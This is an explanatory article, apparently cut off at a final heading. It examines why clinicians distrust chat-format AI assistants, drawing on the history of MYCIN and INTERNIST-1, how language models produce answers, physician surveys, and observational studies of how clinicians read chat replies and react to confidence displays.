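# Why clinicians distrust chat-format AI assistants

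## What is a chat-format assistant, and how does it differ from older decision support?

Clinical decision support is any software that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient. Hospitals have had it for decades, mostly as electronic reference books and automatic warnings. A chat-format assistant is a newer kind that a clinician questions in free text and that replies in prose, over one or more turns. Its answers come from a language model, a kind of AI trained on large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI released the best-known chat-format assistant, ChatGPT, in November 2022. By June 2026, about 700,000 American clinicians were using OpenEvidence, a medical assistant, each month, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Many clinicians nevertheless object to relying on such tools in patient care.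 Part of the reason is how much work each kind of decision support leaves to the person using it.

### One dose, three tools

Bennett and Scott's *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* demonstrates MYCIN, a computer program of the 1970s, using the case of a 70 kg man with failing kidneys whose doctor wants to give him gentamicin, an antibiotic. Healthy kidneys clear the drug from the blood within hours, but his take longer. The usual dose at the usual interval can therefore build up to a toxic level, while too small a dose won't stop the infection. The doctor has one number to go on, the creatinine clearance, which measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The man's is about 43 ml a minute, compared with a normal 100.

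The doctor can look the drug up. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance* likens reference works such as UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice to encyclopedias. Their publishers condense guidelines, current practice and new evidence into entries, usually for subscribers. The doctor starts the exchange and types little, perhaps only the drug's name. Editors wrote the entry for patients in general, and every reader of the current version sees the same text. The doctor still has to find the passage on kidney function, decide which band this man falls into and do the arithmetic. This is tedious, but a colleague who opens the same entry can repeat every step.

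An alert appears without the doctor asking a question. It is built into the electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's notes, results and orders, and it fires when an order meets a preset condition. Here the condition might be an order for gentamicin combined with a high creatinine result. *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes the most basic systems as matching one patient's characteristics against a computerized knowledge base. The doctor types only the order, a box appears with a warning and sometimes a lower dose, and the doctor accepts or overrides it. Because the software starts the exchange, it can warn a doctor who never thought about the kidneys, but it also interrupts doctors who did. Rajashekar and colleagues note that poorly designed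 alerts lead to high override rates and to "alert fatigue", in which clinicians stop heeding them. An alert is also limited to what its rule checks, so if the man's kidneys have got much worse since his last blood test, a rule that reads that test will miss the change.

With a chat-format assistant, the doctor again starts the exchange, but can type in the whole problem, including the infection, the patient's weight, today's and yesterday's creatinine, and the other drug he is taking that also harms the kidneys. The assistant replies with a few paragraphs about this particular patient, giving a dose, an interval, some reasons and probably a recommendation to measure blood levels. If the interval does not suit the ward, the doctor can say so and get a revised answer, which neither the reference entry nor the alert allows.

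The doctor still has to verify the answer, which means checking it against sources, the patient's record and clinical judgement before acting on it. There is no obvious point at which this checking is complete. The doctor has to make sure that the reply uses the right weight and a suitable formula, that the recommended dose appears in the source, and that the question left out nothing important. If the doctor forgets a detail, the assistant shows no error message and gives a confident answer about a slightly different patient. The doctor has to do all this at the point of care, when and where the patient is being treated, and may have only a few minutes.

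Clinicians often use chat-format assistants much like older reference works. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test clinicians or AI systems. They found that the clinicians mostly looked up facts and confirmed what they already thought.

### How a language model produces an answer

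A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that at each step the model calculates how probable every item in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The numbers used in the calculation come from training on enormous collections of text.

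Most products pick each word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, because always picking the likeliest word tends to make prose stiff and repetitive. In an invented example, after the words "give gentamicin every", a model might give a 60% probability to 24 hours, 30% to 12 hours and the rest to other intervals. If ten doctors asked the identical question, on average four would get an interval other than 24 hours. Each reply would go on to justify its interval, because the model continues from the text it has already written.

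Randomness is only one reason a chat assistant's answers vary. Rahdari and colleagues report from earlier evaluations that outputs also depend on how the user words the question, how much information it contains, and the order of that information. Two doctors who describe the same patient differently may therefore get different doses, even from a product with all randomness turned off. The maker may also replace the model from one day to the next. Editors update reference entries too, but each update applies to everyone at once.

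This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from likely ones. The likely continuation is usually correct, which is why these systems do well on medical exams. When it is not, the result is a hallucination, a statement that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. In a glossary for clinicians in *Novelty to necessity*, Beltrani, Giannini and colleagues (2026) call hallucination a primary safety risk.

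The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a chosen collection, such as journal articles or a hospital's own guidelines, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The reply can then draw on and cite a dosing guideline published last month, after the model's training ended. Rajashekar and colleagues built an assistant for bleeding in the upper gut this way. They limited it to clinical guidelines and the output of a risk calculator to reduce hallucinations and variation between replies.

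Retrieval gives the doctor a source to read, which is better than an unsourced answer, but it does not guarantee that the search found the right passage or that the model rendered it correctly. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) relays a warning from an editorial in the medical journal JAMA that a reference does not ensure that the interpretation is right or that it applies to the patient concerned. For example, an answer about gentamicin could accurately cite a paper on once-daily dosing in people with healthy kidneys, but following that paper could be dangerous for a patient with impaired kidneys.

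### What is on offer in late 2026

General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept questions on any subject. They aren't linked to the patient's chart unless somebody sets that up, so the doctor has to type in details such as weight and creatinine. The doctor also has to leave out the patient's name, because the safety framework that Beltrani and colleagues propose forbids entering identifiable patient data into any system that is not secure, compliant and approved by the institution.

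OpenEvidence is one of the medical assistants that search the literature and cite it. The entrepreneur Daniel Nadler founded the company in 2022, and investors recently valued it at $15 billion (Stenlund, 2026, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*). In July 2026 it added a feature that rates the quality of the studies behind an answer in real time, using GRADE, a standard framework for judging medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). Two months later it released three new models, free to clinicians in the United States. Another of its models, Darwin, got the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, according to Bruce (2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

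Most published evaluations of chat-format assistants test diagnosis and exam questions, but clinicians mostly ask about treatment. The article *OpenEvidence* concludes that the reliability of these tools in choosing a treatment or a dose remains largely unknown. A perfect exam score is therefore limited reassurance that an assistant would give good advice on treating the man with failing kidneys.

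Other assistants are built into the health record. Epic, a large American supplier of record software, has a tool for outpatient visits that draws insights from the patient's record. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it. Hospitals can also build their own assistants. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that added a chat assistant to its Epic system and ran the model on its own computers to keep patient data on site. The assistant draws on the patient's data, internal and regional documents, and the medical literature. Staff used it mainly to summarize records, find information and draft notes, so a dosing question would have been a less typical use.

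These categories have begun to overlap. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced connections that let clinicians query patient records from within ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for medical organizations (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT*). Epic moved in the opposite direction in October, when it launched Connectors that let its AI tools, Art, Emmie and Penny, fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

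The doctor with the gentamicin question has to type in the patient's numbers unless the assistant is linked to the chart. The link prevents typing errors, but the doctor then needs to check which creatinine result the assistant used, because a patient who has spent a week in hospital has many.

### MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek oracle"

Typed conversation between doctors and computers is about fifty years old. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which used rules from experts to advise on infections. It printed numbered questions, and the physician typed short answers. In Bennett and Scott's demonstration, impaired kidney function first comes up at question 48.

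The program then estimated the creatinine clearance from the blood results and worked out Q, the speed at which this patient eliminates the drug as a fraction of the normal speed:

Q = (a + b × patient's clearance) / (a + b × normal clearance)

Here *a* is the share of the drug that leaves the body each hour by routes other than the kidneys, and *b* is how steeply elimination rises with creatinine clearance. For this man, Q was 0.57. The normal dose was 119 mg every 8 hours. MYCIN offered one regimen that kept the interval and multiplied the dose by Q, giving about 70 mg every 8 hours. Another kept the dose and divided the interval by Q, giving 119 mg every 14 hours. The physician could also enter a more convenient interval, such as 12 hours, which gave a dose of 105 mg.

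A single patient can have several defensible doses, so some of the variation between chat answers is harmless. But MYCIN displayed the alternatives side by side, with a graph of the blood levels each would produce, while a doctor who asks a chat-format assistant once may see only one of them. When a doctor asked how MYCIN had calculated a dose, it printed the formula it had run. A language model generates its explanation word by word, just as it generated the dose, and unless the product used a separate calculator, the explanation may not match whatever produced the number.

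Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its developers' account, attributes this mostly to "mundane reasons" that had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. A physician had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about lab results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy machine, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The physician also could not volunteer a crucial fact until the program reached the relevant question.

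INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was a program for diagnosis across internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) report in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that it held profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, and lost points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that were absent. On 19 difficult published cases, the program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its developers judged it not reliable enough for clinical use. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time.

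In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that an overambitious model of decision support had helped keep diagnostic programs out of clinical practice. In the "Greek oracle" model, the physician brings a case, answers the machine's questions and receives its conclusion. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal creator, agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* that the model wasted physicians' skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over how the program applied its knowledge to a case. Miller's 2010 history adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when faced with a difficult case. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, therefore offered a set of small functions that ran in seconds to a few minutes. In one, the physician proposed a diagnosis, and the program listed the findings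 that fitted it, the expected findings that were absent and those still worth looking for.

Chat-format assistants address part of this criticism. The clinician now chooses the question, volunteers whatever seems important and can change course at any point. But the reply still tends to be a finished pronouncement, and clinicians raise three objections to acting on it. First, asking the question and checking the answer take time that a clinician does not have at the point of care. Second, the clinician is responsible for the decision and can be sued for malpractice if it harms the patient and falls below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent clinician in the circumstances. Third, a fluent answer may be wrong in ways that a busy reader misses, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

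## How many clinicians use these assistants, and what do they say worries them?

Most American physicians now use some form of AI at work, and most think it helps them care for patients. Clinicians could still distrust chat-format assistants, since the surveys mostly cover "AI" in general and a doctor can use a tool every day while doubting its output.

### What American physicians use AI for

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026, for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI. The physicians saw a list of 17 uses of AI and ticked those they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered this question, 72% ticked at least one, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

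The AMA usually quotes a higher number. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that over 80% of physicians use AI professionally. The survey's figure is 81%, which combines the 72% with another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Some of that 9% may use AI without noticing it, for instance inside their record software, but they have hardly decided to rely on it.

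Use has nearly doubled since 2023 even on the lower figure. The exact growth is uncertain because the AMA changed the survey. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, and in 2026 the AMA lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began counting partly completed questionnaires. These changes seem too small to explain most of the rise.

The AMA figures for seven of the uses show where the growth came from:

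| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

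Physicians mostly use AI to look things up and to write. Fewer than one in five use it for diagnosis, and that share has grown slowly. Physicians also expected the gap to last. Among those who considered each use relevant to their work, 70% already had AI summaries of research or expected to have them by the end of 2026, compared with 45% for assistive diagnosis.

The same physicians named diagnostic ability and work efficiency as the areas where they expected AI to help most, so their concerns probably don't come from a belief that AI is bad at diagnosis. A likelier explanation is that some outputs are easier to check than others. A doctor can compare a draft note with a visit that just ended, but a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for weeks. The AMA did not test this explanation.

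The categories also overlap. A doctor who asks an assistant how often to give gentamicin to a man with failing kidneys would probably tick "summaries of medical research and standards of care", even though the doctor will use the answer to decide his treatment. The low figure for diagnosis therefore does not show that doctors rarely use AI in decisions about individual patients.

*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians in a later Doximity survey used AI daily, and that their use was spreading from administrative work to decision support such as literature searches. Doximity runs an online network for doctors and offers them AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in reporting high use.

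### How many of them use a chat-format assistant?

None of these figures directly measures how many clinicians use chat-format assistants. Visit notes often come from "ambient" software, which listens to the consultation and drafts the note without the doctor typing a question. A chart summary may appear at the press of a button in the health record. Research summaries are the closest match to what a chat-format assistant does, so 39% is a reasonable but rough guess for early 2026.

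The AMA also asked physicians about their personal use of AI, and 77% reported using it at least once a week. But the question covered AI-assisted internet searches, customer service bots and image generators as well as chatbots like ChatGPT, so the 77% could include physicians who only read the AI summaries above their search results.

The answers also depend on who is asked, what they are asked, and what period the question covers. In a Gallup survey of employed adults in October and November 2025, 41% of healthcare workers, a group that includes receptionists and billing staff, said they used AI in their jobs at least occasionally (Becker's Hospital Review, *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks including medication checks and administrative drafts.

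Surveys that ask about chatbots by name tend to be older. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 1,006 general practitioners (GPs), the United Kingdom's family doctors, about ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI. One in five had used such a tool in clinical practice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) covers 160 of these users, of whom 47 had used the tools for documentation and 45 for help with a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The 45 who used them for diagnosis were less than 5% of all the GPs surveyed.

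Blease and colleagues surveyed another 1,005 GPs in January 2025 and found that 75% had not used generative AI (the broader class of AI that produces text, images or sound) to assist with clinical work. If the two surveys are comparable, use rose by about five percentage points in a year. Both surveys are now too old to show how many GPs use it in late 2026.

Asking about ChatGPT by name may also miss much of today's use. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, clinicians tend to rely on tools made for healthcare, while patients use general platforms such as Google Gemini. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in this claim because it publishes UpToDate, but the wide use of OpenEvidence among American clinicians suggests the claim is at least partly right.

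### What worries them

Few American physicians are outright hostile to AI. In the AMA survey, 76% said it gave them some advantage in caring for patients. Asked how they felt about its growing use, 37% were more excited than concerned and 40% were equally excited and concerned, which leaves at most 23% who were mainly concerned.

Skill loss concerned 88% of physicians, including those who were only mildly concerned. While 70% were somewhat or very concerned that current students and residents would lose skills, only 28% were somewhat or very concerned about losing their own. That share was 35% among physicians with under ten years in practice and 21% among those with over thirty.

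Other surveys found the same worry. Doximity's respondents were concerned about trainees as well as accuracy, and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expected "deskilling" to be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. Because the question was about overreliance, the result does not show that 74% see skills fading now. Deskilling would also make an assistant's answers harder to verify, since a doctor who has never learned to work out a dose unaided would struggle to notice when an assistant gets one wrong.

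Privacy was the only area in which more physicians in the AMA survey expected AI to do harm than good. About 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. A general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser is usually an outside tool.

British GPs were more pessimistic about safety in 2024. Kharko and colleagues found that 54% expected chatbots to increase the risk of harm to patients and 55% expected them to worsen inequalities in care. Two-thirds disagreed that the tools would improve empathy, but 59% at least somewhat agreed that they would improve documentation.

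Percentages like these don't show what kind of harm the doctors had in mind. Zahir, Hussian and colleagues (2025), in *The role of ChatGPT in clinical practice*, interviewed 17 consultants at a teaching hospital in Peshawar, Pakistan, between September 2023 and June 2024. One had come to doubt ChatGPT after getting an answer in which "the content was not right" but "the presentation was perfect". Another would trust it only if its references came from a credible source. A third warned that a doctor who followed it blindly would face legal trouble. The interviews lasted only 8 to 12 minutes, most of the consultants had little experience with ChatGPT, and the versions they discussed were far weaker than today's. The concern about references also carries less weight now that medical assistants cite their sources, but the one about polished errors applies to any system that writes well and is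 sometimes wrong.

Blease and colleagues collected a wider range of comments from British GPs. At the end of their January 2025 survey, 611 GPs added remarks about the topic or the survey itself, averaging 13 words each. Some feared for their jobs, and one reported a discussion over a Christmas meal about retraining as bricklayers. Others thought that AI would miss patients' social cues and hidden agendas, or were sceptical about accountability. A few were delighted, including one who called it "a force for good". Commenting was optional, and GPs who commented were more likely to have used generative AI than those who didn't (28% against 19%), so the remarks don't show how common each worry is.

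These surveys give the least support to the objection that checking takes too long. American physicians expected AI to make their work more efficient. But they were answering about AI in general, and they use it largely for drafting, where it is easy to imagine AI saving time. They might answer differently about typing a question in the middle of a consultation.

### What they say would help

The AMA asked physicians to rate 21 things that might help bring AI tools into their practice. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important to 88%, and assurances of data privacy from their own practice or hospital and its health record vendor were important to 86%. Physicians also wanted a channel for reporting problems, coverage under standard malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with health records. Fewer than half thought it important that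 leaders in their field recommended a tool or that other physicians they knew were using it.

Ratings of this kind run high because respondents don't have to choose between items. Majorities of physicians rated 19 of the 21 items as important. A separate question is more informative because it made them rank seven possible regulatory actions. Clear liability frameworks, meaning rules on who is legally responsible when something goes wrong, had the best average rank and were the first choice of 31%. Monitoring products after release, including reports of harm, came second.

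Clinicians also report a lack of AI training. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received none from any source, and of those who had received some, only 11% described it as "a lot". About 92% wanted more. Several of the British comments also included requests for more training, and one GP wrote that she might be more comfortable with AI after some training. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore be unfamiliarity.

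### Are patients more comfortable with AI than doctors are?

In a Gallup survey released in November 2026, over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). That is more than providers assumed. Yesil reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable, about 20 percentage points too low. These findings show how well clinicians judge their patients' comfort, not how comfortable clinicians are themselves, so they don't support the headline of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

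Patients' answers change with the wording of the question. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that when the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about the use of AI for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable. The majority in the Gallup survey depended on a clinician being able to overrule the AI. If so, patients' comfort depends on checks that clinicians say they have no time to do.

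### Why use is a poor measure of trust

In patient care, trusting an assistant means being willing to act on its answer with little or no checking. A clinician can use one without trusting it. One of the Peshawar consultants interviewed by Zahir and colleagues let ChatGPT draft notes to save time and then reviewed them, because anyone who trusted whatever it generated "might be wrong in doing it". In the AMA survey, both this doctor and one who pasted the draft into the record unread would count as adopters.

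The 2024 British survey contains better evidence, because Kharko and colleagues asked users and non-users the same question about lawsuits. Among GPs who had used chatbots in clinical practice, 31% thought the tools would increase their risk of legal action, compared with 34% of those who had not. (The article's text swaps the overall totals for "increase" and "no change", but its counts for each group show which is which.) The groups differed mainly in how many had formed a view. Nearly half of the non-users answered "don't know", compared with 27% of the users, and users were about twice as likely to expect no change in their risk.

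On other questions, users expected more benefits and less harm than non-users did. Experience may have reassured them, or doctors who were already optimistic may have been more likely to try chatbots. Surveying each doctor only once can't distinguish between these explanations. But one GP who had used generative AI commented in 2025, "Theory sounds good. Dangerous in reality."

Clinicians who don't use these assistants don't necessarily distrust them. Many of the British non-users wrote simply that they had no experience of AI, and some American practices may not offer it.

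The way researchers recruited respondents also makes the results less certain. They recruited for both British surveys through Doctors.net.uk, a professional website, so they could reach only GPs who use it. In 2024, 19% of doctors invited by email completed the survey, as did 4% of those who saw it only on their homepage. The sample differed from the national register in gender, age and region. Each participant in the 2025 survey received a £7.50 shopping voucher. The AMA survey was also voluntary. Doctors with strong feelings for or against AI were probably more likely to take part, and it is hard to tell which way this skewed the results.

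To survey trust, researchers would have to ask doctors how often they had acted on an assistant's answer without opening the source or the patient's chart, and even honest doctors might not remember.

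## How do clinicians read a chat answer?

Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 American clinicians use a language model, so the study didn't rely on the clinicians' memories. Each clinician thought aloud while working through two cases with the model on a 90-minute video call. They used it mainly to look things up and usually ignored most of the answer.

### Two infections and a chat window

The researchers built both cases from the records of real patients, picking moments when the right treatment was debatable. The first patient is a 44-year-old woman with a double lung transplant, pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The antibiotic vancomycin has made her vomit, so the clinician must replace it. She has a severe penicillin allergy and weak kidneys, and the new drug must not interact badly with her anti-rejection drugs. The second patient is a 67-year-old man with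 a kidney transplant who arrives in septic shock with fluid on his lungs. Clinicians had to name their first three actions, then reconsider his antibiotics the next day when the laboratory reported bacteria in his blood.

Seven clinicians used the model however they liked. The other five followed instructions for part of the first case. They wrote a message to a specialist, such as an infectious disease doctor, then opened a new chat, told the model to act as that specialist, and pasted in the case and their question.

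### Looking up and scanning

Clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses, guidelines and contraindications in 86% of encounters (an encounter is one clinician working on one case). One typed "recommended vancomycin dosing adjustments in CKD" (chronic kidney disease). A hospital doctor described the model as "basically like UpToDate but faster". In 82% of encounters, clinicians gave the model enough detail about the patient for it to discuss the whole plan, but they rarely asked it to.

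Clinicians scanned the answer instead of reading it through in 70% of encounters. One clinician worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud, then asked only how to adjust the vancomycin dose for kidney function. The model returned several paragraphs, including reasons and alternative treatments. The clinician scrolled to the dose, stopped there and said, "There's maybe just a couple words that are kind of helpful." Another searched the answer for one drug's name and never went back to the answer.

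One likely reason clinicians distrust chat answers is their length. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compared five models' answers to patients' questions with answers from physicians. The physicians averaged 62 words and the models between 227 and 386. Models are likely to give doctors wordy answers too, even though a doctor checking a dose may want less explanation than a patient.

Clinicians also chose to limit the model's role. Several thought it could reason more deeply but preferred that it didn't. "I'm deliberately keeping it focused, because otherwise it gives me too much," one said. Rahdari and colleagues consider this a rational strategy for busy people who want to make the overall judgement themselves.

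Skimming a chat answer is rational as long as the plan is sound and the clinician has asked the right question. If not, the clinician may skip the paragraph that explains what is wrong. A doctor who scans an answer about gentamicin for the dosing interval could find "every 24 hours" and miss the next sentence, which limits that advice to patients with healthy kidneys.

The number itself may also be wrong. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a patient's record. Clinicians testing it in April 2026 found that it occasionally misread doses written in prose and totaled them incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team corrected the error before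 any affected text reached a patient's chart.

Clinicians in the Rahdari study asked at least one follow-up question in about 40% of encounters. In the rest, they asked only one question, so they did not use the ability to follow up, which is what most distinguishes chat from a reference book.

The researchers also gave everyone three questionnaires about how they think and decide. Only one was linked to a clear difference in behaviour. "Maximizers", who look for the best option and find it hard to commit, mostly wanted the model to confirm a decision. "Satisficers", who settle for a good enough option, asked more open questions, such as which of two drugs would upset the stomach less. With so few people and several scales, this difference could easily be due to chance.

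### Do other clinicians use chat the same way?

Looking things up is common elsewhere, though less dominant. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined the chat logs of physicians who had used GPT-4 on 253 test cases in two randomized trials. They sorted the cases by how much text the physician had entered. "Copy-pasters" entered the whole case, "selective copy-pasters" entered parts of it, "summarizers" described it in their own words and "searchers" typed a short query. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common. One physician who had tried both called copy-pasting a "shotgun" approach for generating ideas and searching a "sniper approach" for a specific question.

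In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany described using a model more like a second opinion. They said they listed possible diagnoses themselves first, then asked the model what they had missed. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. The trainees were describing their own habits in interviews, and people who scan answers may not realize how little they read.

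Duke's logs cover far more use. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks. Yeh and colleagues classified 40% of the tasks as summarizing or synthesizing and 16% as retrieving information. But Scout works on one patient's record and does not recommend treatments, and during the study it handled each task separately, with no conversation. A doctor with hundreds of pages of notes has an obvious reason to want a summary, whereas the clinicians in the Rahdari study had only a short case to read. The logs also don't show how much of each summary anyone read.

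### What writing to a specialist changed

The five clinicians who wrote to a specialist examined the replies more closely. They checked whether the model had identified the main problem and accounted for the constraints in their note. One read the top three recommendations first, then went to a particular section for details. Another objected that "hemodynamic assessment" (checking the circulation) was not really a step, and that the model should have written "put oxygen on his face".

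Rahdari and colleagues attribute the change to familiarity. Clinicians write to specialists all the time and know what a useful reply looks like. Writing the note probably also made them decide what they wanted to know, which gave them something to judge the reply against.

However, the procedure changed several things at once. The prompts were longer, the model was given a role, and the instructions also asked clinicians whether they agreed with the reply and wanted to change their decision. Those questions alone could make someone read more carefully. The two groups also consisted of different people, which may explain some of the difference.

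Rahdari and colleagues did not grade the treatment decisions, so it is unknown whether closer reading improved them. Siden and colleagues had graded decisions, and found that none of their four input styles was associated with higher scores. One physician they interviewed preferred summarizing the case because pasting it in felt like "outsourcing all of my thinking". Another, who had tried both, noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full case that the physician's own summary had glossed over. The specialist exercise reduces the risk of losing such details because the clinician pastes in the case as well as the question, although writing the note takes time.

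### Fourteen ways to show the same advice

After the first seven sessions, the researchers designed 14 alternatives to a chat answer, each displaying the choice between antibiotics in a different way. The five clinicians in the second group went through them, picked about three favourites each and could also mark designs they disliked. These designs drew the clearest reactions:

| Display | What it showed | Marks from clinicians |
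|---|---|---|
| Scores | A score for each antibiotic, with colour-coded reasons | 5 for |
| Cards | Kidney safety, lung penetration and guideline status side by side | 3 for |
| Graph | The path to a choice, including where each option dropped out | 3 for |
| Table | The options and factors in a grid | 2 for |
| Slider | Controls for changing how much each factor counts | 1 against |
| Bulbs | Abstract glowing shapes representing the factors | 1 against |

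The clinicians liked displays that showed everything at once and made the leading option obvious. One described such a display as "something I could glance at during chart review". They also liked that the graph resembled the flowcharts in clinical guidelines. A clinician said it would help explain a decision to someone else, which matters to doctors who worry about having to defend their decisions. But a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the graph would be better evidence of the doctor's reasoning if the doctor had checked each step.

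The clinicians disliked having to work to see information. "If I have to zoom in and out, I'm already annoyed," one said of a display with several levels of detail. Another complained of losing the big picture after opening panels. Typing a follow-up question did not bother them in the same way, because the case and the earlier answer stayed visible. The more inventive designs, including flower petals and drug "orbs" that the user could drag around a tabletop, received no favourable marks.

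Spoken answers are also hard to scan, because they come in a fixed order and at a fixed speed, and the doctor may be trying to listen to the patient at the same time. With a written answer, the doctor can jump to the dose, look across at the blood results and then return to the same line. In interviews, the clinicians were more positive about ambient note-taking software, though one had seen it attribute the doctor's words to the patient.

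None of the 12 tried a voice assistant during the study, and the five who rated the displays did not use them to treat a case. Their reactions show which designs looked quick and familiar. A display that makes the leading option obvious could also make a bad option easier to accept.

### "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence"

The clinicians most disliked stated probabilities. The researchers had prompted the model to attach percentages to its recommendations, and one clinician responded, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Another called the numbers "fake-precise", and a third said the display resembled "a statistics paper, not a clinical tool". Verbal categories did not satisfy them either. When the model sorted diagnoses into "most likely", "less likely" and "rare but possible", a clinician asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?"

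The clinicians' favourite display was the one with scores, so they did not object to numbers in general. Scores rank the antibiotics and give the clinician a top choice, while "63% confidence" means that the choice may be wrong and leaves the clinician to decide what to do about it. But if a language model makes up the numbers, scores are no more reliable than percentages.

A doctor who has time to check only some of an assistant's answers needs to know which ones are doubtful. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, warn that a confidently worded reply can make a question feel settled when it isn't, and so reduce the unease that normally prompts a second look. A chat assistant also rarely challenges the doctor's reasoning the way a colleague might, by looking doubtful or asking a question.

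Other clinicians complain that AI output conveys too little uncertainty. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist objected that "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A clinician can want to be told when the software has no reliable answer and still have no use for a percentage.

There are good reasons to reject the percentage as "fake-precise". It is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 63 of every 100 recommendations labelled "63%" turn out to be right. Rahdari and colleagues told the model to produce the percentages, and they do not report testing them against outcomes.

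Even a calibrated percentage does not tell a doctor what to do. Suppose that, compared with the doctor's own plan, following a correct recommendation would help the patient by an amount *B*, and following a wrong one would cause harm *H*. If the recommendation has a probability *p* of being correct, following it is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the threshold is 50%, and a 63% chance is high enough. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold rises to 75%, and the doctor should check further or keep to the original plan. The clinician who rejected the 63% also said it "doesn't map to any decision I actually make". The complaint was reasonable because the percentage came without a threshold. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends matching uncertainty estimates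 to thresholds that matter clinically. It also warns that clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and treat each output as either right or wrong.

### Does showing uncertainty help?

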